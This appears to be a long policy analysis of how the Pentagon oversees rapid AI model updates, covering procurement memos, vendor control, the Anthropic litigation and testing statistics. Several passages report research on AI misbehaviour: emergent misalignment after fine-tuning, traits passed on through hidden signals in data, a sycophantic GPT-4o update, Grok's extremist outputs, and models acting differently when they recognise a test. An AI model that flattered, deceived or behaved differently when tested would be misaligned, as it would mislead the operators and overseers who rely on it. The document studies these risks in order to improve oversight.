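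The memo gives senior civilians a larger role, mostly in overseeing how fast projects move. Its seven "pace-setting projects" range from GenAI.mil to AI agents for battle management, and their leaders must demonstrate progress every month to the deputy secretary and the under secretary for research and engineering. The AI office must provide monthly figures on how quickly the projects deploy software and complete each cycle of work. The office also ranks a wider group of AI projects by "speed and impact", and future funding is to depend mainly on how much people use a system and what it contributes to missions. The memo does not list error rates or failed tests among the monthly figures, so a deputy secretary could learn that an update had arrived on time without learning that it had made a tool worse.

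A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive requirements that do not come from statute. The memo lists security approvals, testing and certification among the possible "blockers", and tells officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". The board cannot waive the law that established DOT&E and its reports to Congress, but the pathway instruction and the criteria for a continuous ATO are the department's own documents, so the board can presumably waive many of their details. Nothing in the memo requires the board to publish its waivers or report them to Congress, so an overseer could understand the rules and still not know which of them applied to a particular update.

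Courtney considers the board too reactive for the 30-day target because it deals with obstacles only after they have caused delays. A standing arrangement for one service to accept another's approval would save more time. The memo tells the AI office to push for such acceptance but does not make it automatic.

A more detailed instruction, the Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), took effect on 8 September, according to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026). The instruction covers nearly all the department's software, including commercial products and weapon software. Its approach to testing resembles that of the continuous ATO. Teams should treat tests and security scans as "continuous activities, not final gates", and automate as many as they can.

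For AI, the instruction adds a check that the continuous ATO lacks. Each part of the department must set measurable performance benchmarks for an AI system, verify that the system meets them before deployment, and monitor them while it is in use. This is the clearest requirement in the Pentagon's general software rules to check how well a model performs. But the instruction leaves open whether every update counts as a new deployment. If it does, the targeting aid must pass its benchmarks again whenever the model changes. Otherwise, a problem may not be found until monitoring detects it, after soldiers have started to use the new version.

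Several other provisions bear on what an overseer can learn:

- Suppliers must report critical security flaws within a period that the department's chief information officer sets. There is no equivalent duty to report that a model now behaves differently.
- Teams must record the AI models, versions and important datasets "used to generate or test software". That wording plainly covers an AI assistant that writes code, but less plainly covers the targeting model inside the finished product.
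- Contracts must give the government access to suppliers' performance data, through clauses from the FAR and related rules. Under an OTA, which the same instruction makes a default for the pathway, negotiators would have to write the access in.
- The instruction does not cover software developed with research and prototype funds until it enters acquisition or operational use. A prototype OTA paid for with such funds could therefore go through many versions before these rules apply.

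AI may also increase the number of updates, since programmers now use it to write them. The instruction classes code from an AI assistant as "unverified input" and requires a person to review and approve any change containing it that affects security or safety. This protects against careless automation, but the reviewer can work for the programme or its supplier.

### When a new model counts as routine maintenance

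Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, tested whether the pathway gives a programme office enough guidance to manage AI. Real programmes are hard to observe because they take years and many of their documents are private, so the researchers imagined two programmes and worked through the planning each would have to do under the written rules.

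The first was a targeting aid that combines camera images, radar and intercepted signals, and recommends targets to a human operator. The second was a conventional program that calculates fuel-efficient flight plans. Comparing them let Lugo and Davis separate problems caused by AI from gaps that would affect any software project. They rated the guidance in five areas as "explicit", "partial" or "absent". Guidance was explicit if a rule gave a direct order, named a responsible person, specified required content or set a trigger for a decision. It was partial if it was relevant but too vague to apply consistently, and absent if there was no meaningful guidance.

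| Area | Rating for the targeting aid | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Explicit | The AI-specific advice is in separate guidance that an office may overlook |
| Data and data rights | Partial | Minimum standards for the origin, labelling and versions of training data |
| Cybersecurity and traceability | Partial | A record linking each release to its data, model and settings |
| Management after fielding | Partial | Triggers for retraining and renewed approval |
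| Human oversight | Partial | A required document or review to confirm that operators can supervise and override the system |

They did not rate guidance as absent in any area, and found it generally adequate for the flight planner. The problem was therefore specific to AI. Useful rules existed, but a programme office had to know about them and collect them from many documents. For example, government-wide guidance from the White House budget office describes contract terms that require a new version to meet set standards before deployment and allow the government to return to the old one. The pathway instruction does not point the programme manager to those terms.

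Because of this gap, a team may treat a material change to a model as an ordinary software update and skip the checks that an unpredictable system needs. Lugo and Davis call this "procedural flattening." A programmer who corrects a fuel formula in the flight planner can usually tell which results will change, but nobody can list in advance all the images that a retrained targeting model will classify differently. Yet both changes can pass through the same backlog, security scans and release decision. Everyone involved may follow the rules, so an inspector general would find no violation.

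Incomplete records make the problem worse. If the targeting aid starts to fail, its managers may be unable to tell whether the cause is an attack on the code, corrupted training data or a flaw in the supplier's model. They may also be unable to return with confidence to a version that worked. Lugo and Davis propose an AI branch of the pathway, where plans would have to specify what triggers retraining, a return to the old version or a new approval.

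Lugo and Davis acknowledge most of the study's limits. One person assigned all the ratings, the targeting aid is fictional, and the analysis covers planning but not actual releases. The results may not apply to simpler office tools such as GenAI.mil. The list of policies also dates from November 2025, before the January memo and the September instruction. The new benchmarks partly address the study's concern about management after fielding, but the instruction does not define a material change. The study is good evidence that the written rules permitted flattening, but it does not show how often flattening happens.

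### How many versions behind

The number of newer versions that appear during a review is roughly the length of the review divided by the time between releases. If a vendor releases a version every six weeks, about two newer versions will have appeared by the end of an ATO that takes three months, and about four by the end of one that takes six. The table adds a yearly legislative cycle and a 17-month GAO audit, and shows how the results change if releases come twice as often or half as often.

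| Time between releases | 3-month ATO | 6-month ATO | Yearly legislative cycle | 17-month GAO audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 4 | 9 | 17 | 25 |
| 6 weeks | 2 | 4 | 9 | 12 |
| 12 weeks | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The six-week interval is an illustrative assumption. Companies release models at irregular intervals and differ in what they call a new version, so an overseer should use the supplier's actual release dates. The armed forces need not install every release. At the six-week pace, a programme that took every third version would put about three a year into service.

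The 30-day target discourages such skipping. If the Pentagon met it exactly, a version released on day 0 would reach users on day 30, and its successor, released on day 42, would replace it on day 72. A reviewer would have 30 days to finish before anyone used the version and 72 days to finish before it was replaced. A three-month review would end after the version had been replaced.

With an ordinary ATO, slow approval limits how often a system can change. A continuous ATO removes that limit because security staff no longer have to approve each release. The number of versions in a yearly cycle then depends on the vendor and the programme office. Congress and GAO work no faster under this arrangement, and they lose some of the time that the approval delay used to give them.

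### When delay does harm

The Pentagon has a serious case for updating AI quickly. The January memo describes military AI as a race in which the armed forces cannot rely on models that are "months or years old" and must update them "faster than the enemy can adapt". The older pathway instruction argues more modestly that frequent small releases reduce costs and the risk of delivering something obsolete. Users can also correct a mistake before developers have spent years building on it.

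The argument for releasing updates quickly is strongest for security fixes, because delaying a patch for a long review can be more dangerous than installing it. It is also strong when an enemy has found a countermeasure. If new camouflage prevents recognition software from telling a tank from a civilian lorry, soldiers and civilians both have reason to want a retrained version soon.

Suppose the targeting aid examines 1,000 vehicles a week and misidentifies 50 of them. A 13-week wait for approval of a retrained version causes 260 avoidable errors if that version would misidentify only 30 a week, but prevents 260 errors if it would misidentify 70. Officials cannot know which is the case until someone has tested the new version on the vehicles soldiers encounter in the field. Most of the harm from delay therefore comes from time when nobody is testing, such as weeks spent waiting for a signature.

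The 30-day target is harder to justify on these grounds, because it applies to every new model whether or not the old one has a fault. A public release shows that a company considers the model ready for its customers, but it is little evidence that soldiers need the model or that it does their work better. If a new model for an office chatbot disappoints, users may lose some time and can return to the old one within days, but people using a targeting aid can make many irreversible decisions in a month.

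## Who controls an update: the vendor, the integrator or the government

The Pentagon's software rules are written as if a programme office decides when to install a new version, but the office can do so only if it controls the software. A vendor, the company that makes the model, may run it on its own servers and change it there. An integrator, the company that builds the model into a larger military system, may choose which model its product uses. Officials may therefore be unable to refuse an update, and an overseer may not know whom to ask about it.

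### Three ways to deploy a model

A vendor that runs its model in its own cloud can change the model, its instructions or the filters that requests pass through overnight, and every user gets the change at once. The vendor can usually see the requests, unless the contract or security rules prevent this. Officials who dislike a change can only complain or stop using the service, unless they negotiated a right to the old version.

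The government can instead hold a fixed copy of the model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the best public description of this arrangement, which was used for Claude Gov, the version of Anthropic's model for national security users. After delivery, Anthropic could not "access, alter, or shut down" the model. To change it, the company had to train and supply a replacement model, which the Pentagon and outside cloud providers tested before approving. A monitoring program gave each prompt a risk score but could not block anything, and Anthropic could see neither the prompts nor the scores. Much of this comes from a declaration by Anthropic's head of public-sector work, but the government did not dispute it.

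Even when a copy of a model is fixed, the people who run it can rewrite its instructions, connect a new tool or give it new data without involving the vendor. An overseer could not learn about such a change by asking Anthropic.

When an integrator embeds a vendor's model in its own product, the government may have no direct contract with the vendor for that use. A separate commercial agreement between the integrator and the vendor may then govern how the armed forces use the model, as Tillipman (2026) points out in *Military AI Policy by Contract*. Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, gives the example of Claude inside Palantir's Maven Smart System. An official who wants to reverse an update has to ask the integrator, which can restore the earlier model only if its agreement with the vendor allows it. The embedded model can also be a fixed copy, as it was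 for many military users of Claude.

The table shows the likely position under each arrangement when the contract is silent.

| | Vendor's cloud | Government's fixed copy | Integrator's product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change behaviour | The vendor, at any time | The government, through instructions, data and tools; the vendor, only by supplying a new model | The integrator; also the vendor, if the product relies on the vendor's cloud |
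| Who can see use | The vendor, within security rules | The government and any contractor that hosts the copy | The integrator, and whoever it shares records with |
| Who can refuse or reverse an update | The vendor | The government | The integrator, within the limits of its agreement with the vendor |
| What an overseer could demand | The vendor's dated log of changes to the model and filters | The old and new copies, the test results and the approval | Both contracts, and a list of which model ran when |

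A fixed copy of the model is the easiest arrangement to oversee, because auditors have their strongest rights over material the department itself holds and testers can run the old and new copies side by side. In a vendor's cloud, the old version may be gone by the time anyone asks for it. But a flaw in a fixed copy stays until a replacement arrives, and nobody outside the government and its contractors can see how they use the model.

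### What OpenAI kept in its 2026 agreement

OpenAI agreed on 27 February 2026 to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks, and published some of the terms in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The Pentagon may use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". OpenAI keeps "full discretion" over what it calls its safety stack, the filters and other controls around the model. OpenAI itself runs and updates the stack's classifiers, which are programs that sort requests or answers so that the company can flag or block some of them.

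The OpenAI models run only in the cloud, not on devices such as drones, and OpenAI employees with security clearances work alongside the users. The company argues that this lets it check that nobody uses its models to conduct mass domestic surveillance, direct autonomous weapons or make high-stakes automated decisions.

The published terms do not require OpenAI to tell the Pentagon before changing a filter, and they do not give the Pentagon a right to delay the change. The full agreement may include both provisions, and an overseer with access to it should check for them first. Tillipman adds that OpenAI has not disclosed whether the agreement is an OTA or a standard contract, so outsiders cannot tell which procedure would apply to a dispute.

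A dispute could arise if OpenAI tightened its filter on questions about explosives and a bomb-disposal team found that the system no longer answered them. In 2025, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, had a similar problem, though they could presumably wait for a solution more easily than a bomb-disposal team could. The ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of their prompts, and Anthropic had to work with the government and other companies to fix this.

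Tillipman asks which provision prevails when a filter blocks a lawful use, and the published terms support either answer. OpenAI could argue that the Pentagon agreed to a system that includes the filters, and that the phrase "safety and oversight protocols" covers them. The Pentagon could reply that permission for all lawful purposes means little if the supplier can narrow it with an update. The Pentagon's January AI strategy supports its reading, since it directs officials to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman takes this to cover technical filters as well as contract terms. The General Services Administration has drafted a similar rule for civilian purchases, which would bar AI systems from refusing requests because of a supplier's own policies.

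In practice, the filter prevails at first because only OpenAI can change it. Over the following weeks, the Pentagon has more power because it can press for a looser filter or move its work to another supplier. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies for its classified networks by May 2026, and argues that using several suppliers weakens each one's ability to enforce its own policies. Google's agreement reportedly gives the company no veto over lawful operations.

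Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, seems to take much the same view. Tillipman quotes Altman telling employees he hoped good models would keep the government willing to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". Altman also expected at least one competitor to offer the Pentagon whatever it wanted. But changing supplier is a drastic way to refuse a filter update, because it replaces the entire base model.

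### The Anthropic dispute and the two rulings

Anthropic had less technical control than OpenAI but insisted on firmer contractual limits. According to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026), the January strategy ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. A supplier could no longer forbid a use that the law allowed. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, gave the company until 27 February to drop them, and it refused. In early March Hegseth designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws, and the department ordered its products removed from Pentagon systems within 180 days.

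The government's reasons shifted during the litigation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, first warned that the company might disable Claude or alter it during an operation. Anthropic then gave evidence that it could not access a deployed model. Government lawyers replied that their true concern was a "poisoned" update rather than real-time access. By this they meant a new version that the company had secretly trained to follow its own moral and policy judgments.

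On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, set aside the designation under one of the two laws. That law addresses the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin found no reason to expect sabotage, and ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. The Pentagon did not discuss in its record why its own tests of each new model would fail to reveal hidden biases. Lin acknowledged that many defence technology suppliers could try to slip an unwanted function into an update undetected, but this meant the danger was not specific to Anthropic.

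Lin also found that the Pentagon had failed in a legal duty to Congress. The secretary must tell the relevant committees which less intrusive measures the department considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent six identical notices without this explanation, so the committees lacked the information they needed to judge the decision.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, under a 2018 law with a broader definition of risk. The law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function, and the majority held that this requires no bad motive. Anthropic had argued that it had no remote "kill switch". The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon cannot rely on AI systems "trapped in amber". *Anthropic Loses D.C.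 Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog report by Bot Mutiny, quotes the judges at length and is the fullest public account apart from the opinion.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was aimed at deceptive and subversive acts, not at a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits on its product. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

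The rulings are legally compatible because the two laws define the risk differently, and the appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. But the rulings rest on different views of updates. Lin gave weight to the Pentagon's ability to test each new model before using it. The appeals court majority thought Anthropic's influence came from the Pentagon's constant need for new models.

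As the majority rightly said, a buyer who needs new models depends on whoever trains them, but this is true of every AI vendor. OpenAI has more immediate influence than Anthropic had, because it can change its filters while the system is in use. OpenAI had accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording and Anthropic had not. The designation therefore excluded one vendor from Pentagon systems and left the department just as dependent on the others for safe updates.

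On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November, Morse predicted that the court, which had not yet announced a decision, would probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). By then the case had taken more than eight months, enough time for a vendor that releases a model every six weeks to produce about six, and neither court had examined a particular update.

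### Who should decide and who can notice misuse

The government's main argument is democratic. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can forbid a use of AI that it considers wrong, but nobody elects a company's executives. There is also a practical argument that officers under attack may not have time to call a company for an exception. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a meeting in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of their limits.

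Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, Thayer makes a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of a tool that missions depend on. Updates strengthen this objection, because officers can plan around a limit they know about, but a new version may add unannounced ones. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that a government lawyer told the appeals court there was a "very real prospect of new red lines".

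Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He said the company had never objected to a particular operation, and he presented its limit on autonomous warfare as a judgment about what Claude could do reliably, which is a question on which a vendor has expertise. The limit on surveillance rests partly on Anthropic's view that existing law does not address what AI makes possible. That is a political judgment, and the company has no special authority to make it for the country.

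Vendors have a better claim to a role in detecting misuse. A classifier can flag a prohibited use within seconds, while an auditor may not arrive until a year later. A vendor that runs its own cloud may therefore be the only party outside the armed forces able to notice misuse as it happens. Anthropic could not detect misuse of the fixed copies of its models because it could not see the prompts. OpenAI may be able to, if its filters and cleared staff have access to enough of the work.

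A vendor that detects misuse helps civilian oversight only if it can tell an overseer. OpenAI's published terms don't mention reporting to Congress or an inspector general. If the government breaks the agreement, the remedy OpenAI describes is to terminate it. The company could then no longer watch for further misuse, and secrecy rules might prevent it from explaining why it left.

Vendors also have reason to stay quiet. One of the Pentagon's stated grounds for distrusting Anthropic was that an executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use. If such a question can count against a supplier, other vendors will hesitate to raise an alarm. An agreement could reduce the problem by having the vendor report suspected misuse to a cleared inspector general, while the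 government keeps the power to decide.

### Whether contracts can take the place of law

Tillipman calls the present system "regulation by contract" and argues that it cannot replace public law. A statute follows a public debate and applies to every supplier, but a contract binds only its parties, who can rewrite it in private. OpenAI and the Pentagon amended theirs within days, after users boycotted the company and hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position. The new wording, which Altman announced on social media, provides that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons".

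Tillipman doubts that the amendment achieves much. The word "intentionally" may exclude information about Americans that the system produces during another task. The government also interprets the relevant laws first, and a contractor that disagrees may wait months or years for a ruling. Termination comes too late to prevent the use that prompted it. Tillipman concedes that a filter can stop a forbidden use as it is attempted, but the Pentagon's dislike of such constraints makes that protection uncertain.

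The best reply is that the contract term "any lawful use" already makes public law the limit. If Congress bans a use, the ban applies to every supplier at once, and nobody has to renegotiate. A company's private red lines fit Tillipman's ideal less well because no legislature has voted on them.

A contract can also preserve a rule that the government could otherwise change alone. OpenAI says its agreement holds the Pentagon to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today". One of these rules is the Pentagon's own directive on autonomous weapons. Michael told a Senate hearing in May that the policy on such weapons "absolutely needs updating", according to Fudan University. If the Pentagon loosened the directive, OpenAI's contract would, by the company's account, still require compliance with the 2023 version.

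This reply is weaker in practice than in theory. Secrecy makes it hard for Congress to know what to forbid and hard for people harmed by a military AI system to sue. The frozen rules depend on contract text that the public has not seen in full, and on OpenAI's willingness to enforce them against a powerful customer. Tillipman is therefore right that limits on surveillance and the use of force belong in statute, where they would bind every vendor and outlast any one contract.

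The argument applies less fully to updates. Congress could hardly specify how each of eight companies should adjust its filters, or how long each old model should remain available. Negotiators can write such details for a particular system and revise them as it changes. But Congress could require every military AI contract to cover notice of updates, access to the old and new versions, and a protected way for vendors to report misuse. Each vendor would then not have to bargain alone for those terms with a department that can exclude it.

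## Why testing one version says little about the next

An overseer who has notice of an update and access to both versions still has to find out how differently they behave. With ordinary software, an engineer can compare two versions line by line and focus tests on the lines that changed. This does not work for a learned model, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers (its weights) that training adjusts. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) states that changes such as retraining typically affect all the weights at once. The code that runs the model can stay identical, and nobody can tell from reading the new weights which answers will change.

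### Side effects of retraining

Developers often adapt a finished model by fine-tuning it, or training it further on a small set of examples. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks*, fine-tuned models to write code with security holes. After this training, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave hostile or harmful answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, according to Nature Asia's *人工知能* (2026), a Japanese summary of the study. The original model gave no such answers.

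*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared when the researchers presented the same flawed code as material for a security course. A reviewer who looked only at the code could not have told the harmful update from the nearly harmless one.

Even a review of the complete training data may not reveal that it will make a model misaligned. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which a misaligned model generated sequences of numbers. Researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 187 (California's penal code section on murder), but training another model on the remaining numbers could still make it misaligned.

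Not all models develop side effects this severe. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent broad misalignment in only two of 12 openly available models. It appeared late in training, after the models had learned the intended task, so stopping earlier could avoid it. But the problem was concentrated in the largest models, and it also occurred in GPT-4o. The paper's military example is a defence ministry that trains a model to refuse fewer requests and ends up with one that deceives its users. This example is plausible because the Pentagon wants fewer refusals.

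Researchers disagree about the cause. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* traces the effect to an internal pattern that exists before fine-tuning and that four unrelated subjects share. Suppressing the pattern during fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to an untouched model produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of cases. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) still calls the explanation contested. For now, it is hard to predict an update's side effects from a description of the update.

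Milder side effects are probably a more common problem for military users. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five models to sound warmer without changing the content of the example answers. The models' error rates on factual and medical questions rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points, and by 11 points when users stated a false belief in their question. Yet scores on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and refusal of harmful requests mostly held steady. Two models trained in the same way to sound colder did not become consistently less reliable, so the warm tone probably caused the extra errors. An officer who writes "I think this is an ammunition depot" could get worse advice after an update meant only to make an assistant more pleasant.

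*Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) looked for such effects in 213 fine-tuned models shared online, comparing each with its original on 1,523 safety-related prompts in 13 categories. The results varied by model and by category. In the test sets, always guessing the most common outcome (safer, riskier or unchanged) was right only 44% to 65% of the time. When asked how their own safety had changed, models without special training answered less accurately than random guessing. A test in one category is therefore weak evidence about the others, and testers cannot rely on asking the model instead.

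### Two commercial updates that went wrong

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks. The update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but together they probably weakened the main training signal, which had limited flattery.

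OpenAI had also tested the combined model. Its automated evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the behaviour was "slightly" off, but the company had no specific test for flattery. It released the update because of the positive results, and later called this the wrong decision.

The checks failed partly because they did not measure the trait that had changed, and partly because users' approval was misleading, since people tend to like an assistant that agrees with them. This is a particular danger for the Pentagon, whose January strategy ties future funding for AI projects largely to how much people use them. A planning assistant that praised every plan might do well on that measure.

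OpenAI recognised the problem within two days of completing the release. It changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and on Monday began fully restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A few hundred operators of a targeting aid on a classified network would produce far less feedback, and a fault could last longer before anyone saw a pattern.

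Late on 7 July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI changed code outside the model behind its chatbot, Grok. The code prepared requests for the version of Grok that answers posts on the social network X. The change led the chatbot to praise Adolf Hitler and repeat antisemitic conspiracy theories, as Gold reported in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*. It was active for 16 hours before xAI switched the chatbot off.

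The web page *groks instructies* reproduces xAI's explanation. The company normally tests a new language model alone, then connects it to the chatbot and tests the whole system, including its instructions and tools. This time the model had not changed, but the new code had accidentally restored a set of old instructions. xAI does not say whether it ran its usual tests on the code change, but it added new pre-release procedures afterwards.

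These instructions were in plain English, so comparing the old and new text would have revealed the addition, though probably not its effect. xAI had to experiment with the instructions to identify the three lines responsible, which Willison (2025) quotes. One told Grok not to fear offending people, but another merely told it to understand the "tone, context and language" of a post. Grok followed that instruction by matching the tone of extremist posts.

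The Pentagon's AI office announced its agreements with xAI and three other companies on 14 July, six days after xAI switched the chatbot off (CDAO, 2025). The failure did not affect a Pentagon system, and xAI reported that its other Grok services were unaffected. But it shows that certifying a model through tests gives little assurance about a product built around it. Testers need to examine each version as a whole, even when only the code around the model has changed.

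### How many trials each version needs

Suppose testers want to show that a targeting aid labels ambulances as military vehicles in no more than one case in 1,000. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no such error in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5%, which is about 3/*n*. Testers therefore need about 3,000 trials of each version, all without this error, to rule out a rate above one in 1,000 at 95% confidence.

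The table shows how the burden grows, assuming an automated trial takes ten seconds on one computer and a live trial with a crew takes half an hour of an eight-hour working day.

| Error rate to rule out | Trials with no errors | Automated testing | Live testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 300 | 50 minutes | 19 working days |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | 8 hours | 188 working days |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | 3.5 days, running nonstop | 1,875 working days |

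At one new version every six weeks, about six more would appear during 188 working days of live testing.

A sound version can also fail this test through bad luck. If its true error rate is one in 2,000, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without an error. After a single error, testers need about 4,740 trials in total to support the same conclusion.

Comparing two versions also takes many trials. Suppose an update doubles an error rate from 1% to 2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise (80% "power") with a standard two-sided test at the 5% level, testers need about 2,300 trials of each version. The 5% level means a one-in-20 chance of a false alarm when the error rate has not changed.

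False alarms accumulate over a year. If testers examine 12 updates at the 5% level and none has changed the error rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^12, or 46%. (This assumes the 12 results are independent, and it counts apparent improvements as well as declines.) Managers who have investigated several false alarms may dismiss a real one. Testers can cut the yearly chance to about 5% by testing each update at about the 0.4% level, but detecting a rise in the error rate from 1% to 2% then takes about 4,050 trials of each version.

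All these figures assume the trials are independent and representative. Suppose the 3,000 trials are images from 100 video clips, 30 from each. If the model gets one image wrong, it will probably get similar images in the same clip wrong too. With a correlation of 0.5 within each clip, the 3,000 images carry about as much information as 194 independent ones. A perfect score would then rule out only error rates above about 1.5%.

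Trials are representative if they match the conditions in which soldiers will use the system. If a difficult condition such as heavy smoke appears in one of every 200 trials, a set of 3,000 will contain about 15 examples. Even if the model gets all 15 right, its error rate in smoke could be as high as 18%. An overall error rate can therefore hide a dangerous weakness, so rare conditions need their own trials.

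### Making each test cheaper

Testers can save many trials by running both versions on the same cases and studying those where the results differ. If the new version repeats every old mistake and adds as many new ones, detecting a rise in the error rate from 1% to 2% takes about 790 cases, each run on both versions. Six new errors with no corrections would be enough evidence, because if the two versions were equally reliable, six differences would all favor the same version only about 3% of the time. The method saves fewer trials if the new version also corrects some old mistakes, and none if the two versions' errors are unrelated.

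*RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure for such comparisons. For each request *x*, testers record whether version *t* answers, declines, refers the matter to a person or authorises an action. They then calculate the share of requests on which the next version makes a different choice:

D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]

Here gₜ(x) is the choice that version *t* makes. A difference between versions may be an improvement, so D only identifies requests for a person to inspect. It also does not detect changes within an answer. If both versions supply map coordinates but the new coordinates are wrong, D stays at zero, so testers also have to score correctness.

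The proposal uses two sets of requests. A fixed set is a regression test, which repeats earlier tests on a new version to see whether anything has got worse. A fresh set covers new conditions and makes it harder for a supplier to tune the model to questions the supplier already knows. Courtney notes that the Pentagon's test manual addresses a related problem by requiring government test data to be independent of the contractor's training data.

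Automation helps most when a computer can recognise a correct answer, as with labelled images of vehicles. It can also look for changes that nobody thought to test. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) used language models to describe systematic differences in how two versions behave. This worked about as well as a more technical method that examines the models' internal features.

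In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) used another internal method to compare models with different designs. Among other features, they found one that controlled whether a model refused to reproduce copyrighted text. They suggest that comparing versions this way might have revealed the flattery in OpenAI's April update before its release, but nobody has shown that it would have. The method misses fewer differences than earlier methods but raises more false alarms. It also requires access to the model's internals, which the government may have for a fixed copy but usually lacks for a model in a vendor's cloud.

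Testers can sometimes reuse earlier evidence. If an update changes only a targeting aid's map display, they can still use the old camera tests and the evidence about the model's accuracy, but they need to check that operators read the new display correctly. A new base model makes most of the old evidence about behaviour obsolete. Reuse depends on a good rule for sorting changes and a short test of the whole system to catch effects like those in the Grok case.

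The armed services could also reuse one another's evidence, but they are not required to. Courtney writes that each service's testers set their own sample sizes, statistical methods and thresholds. An Air Force program that predicts engine faults would need a new evaluation before the Navy used it on ship turbines. Some of that testing is necessary because the engines and conditions differ, but without common standards, testers may also repeat work that another service has already done.

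### What is hard to automate

People change how they work to suit a tool. Suppose the old version of a targeting aid often missed vehicles under trees, and its operators learned to check there. The new version finds those vehicles but mistakes some tractors for missile launchers. It may make fewer errors overall, yet the operators may catch a smaller share of them because they are still checking under the trees. An automated test of the model would show an improvement even if the operators and the model together had become less accurate. To find this out, testers need to run an operational test with real operators, who also need time to get used to the new version.

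Rare battlefield conditions are also difficult to test because testers may have little data about them. Testers can simulate smoke, jamming or damaged vehicles, but a simulation includes only what its designers thought of, and an enemy will try to do something they didn't anticipate. Lugo and Davis note that AI behaviour can vary so much across inputs and operating conditions that exhaustive testing is infeasible. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and Jiralerspong and Bricken say developers have begun to track this tendency during training.

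Connecting programs multiplies the number of combinations to test. If a targeting aid works with four other programs, and each of the five has three versions in service, there are 243 possible combinations. Most may never occur, and automated tests can cover many of the rest. But a test bench does not always reproduce the delays, missing messages and improvised connections of a real headquarters. The office in charge of one program also may not know that another office has updated its program.

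Testers could reasonably run automated comparisons on every version and save live exercises for updates that could change how people use the system or what it does in combat. An apparently minor update could still have a serious side effect that the automated tests miss.

### Checking which version is running

Test results are useful only if the armed forces are running the version the testers examined, and a model's name is not enough to confirm this. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which researchers tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart. The name had not changed, but the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

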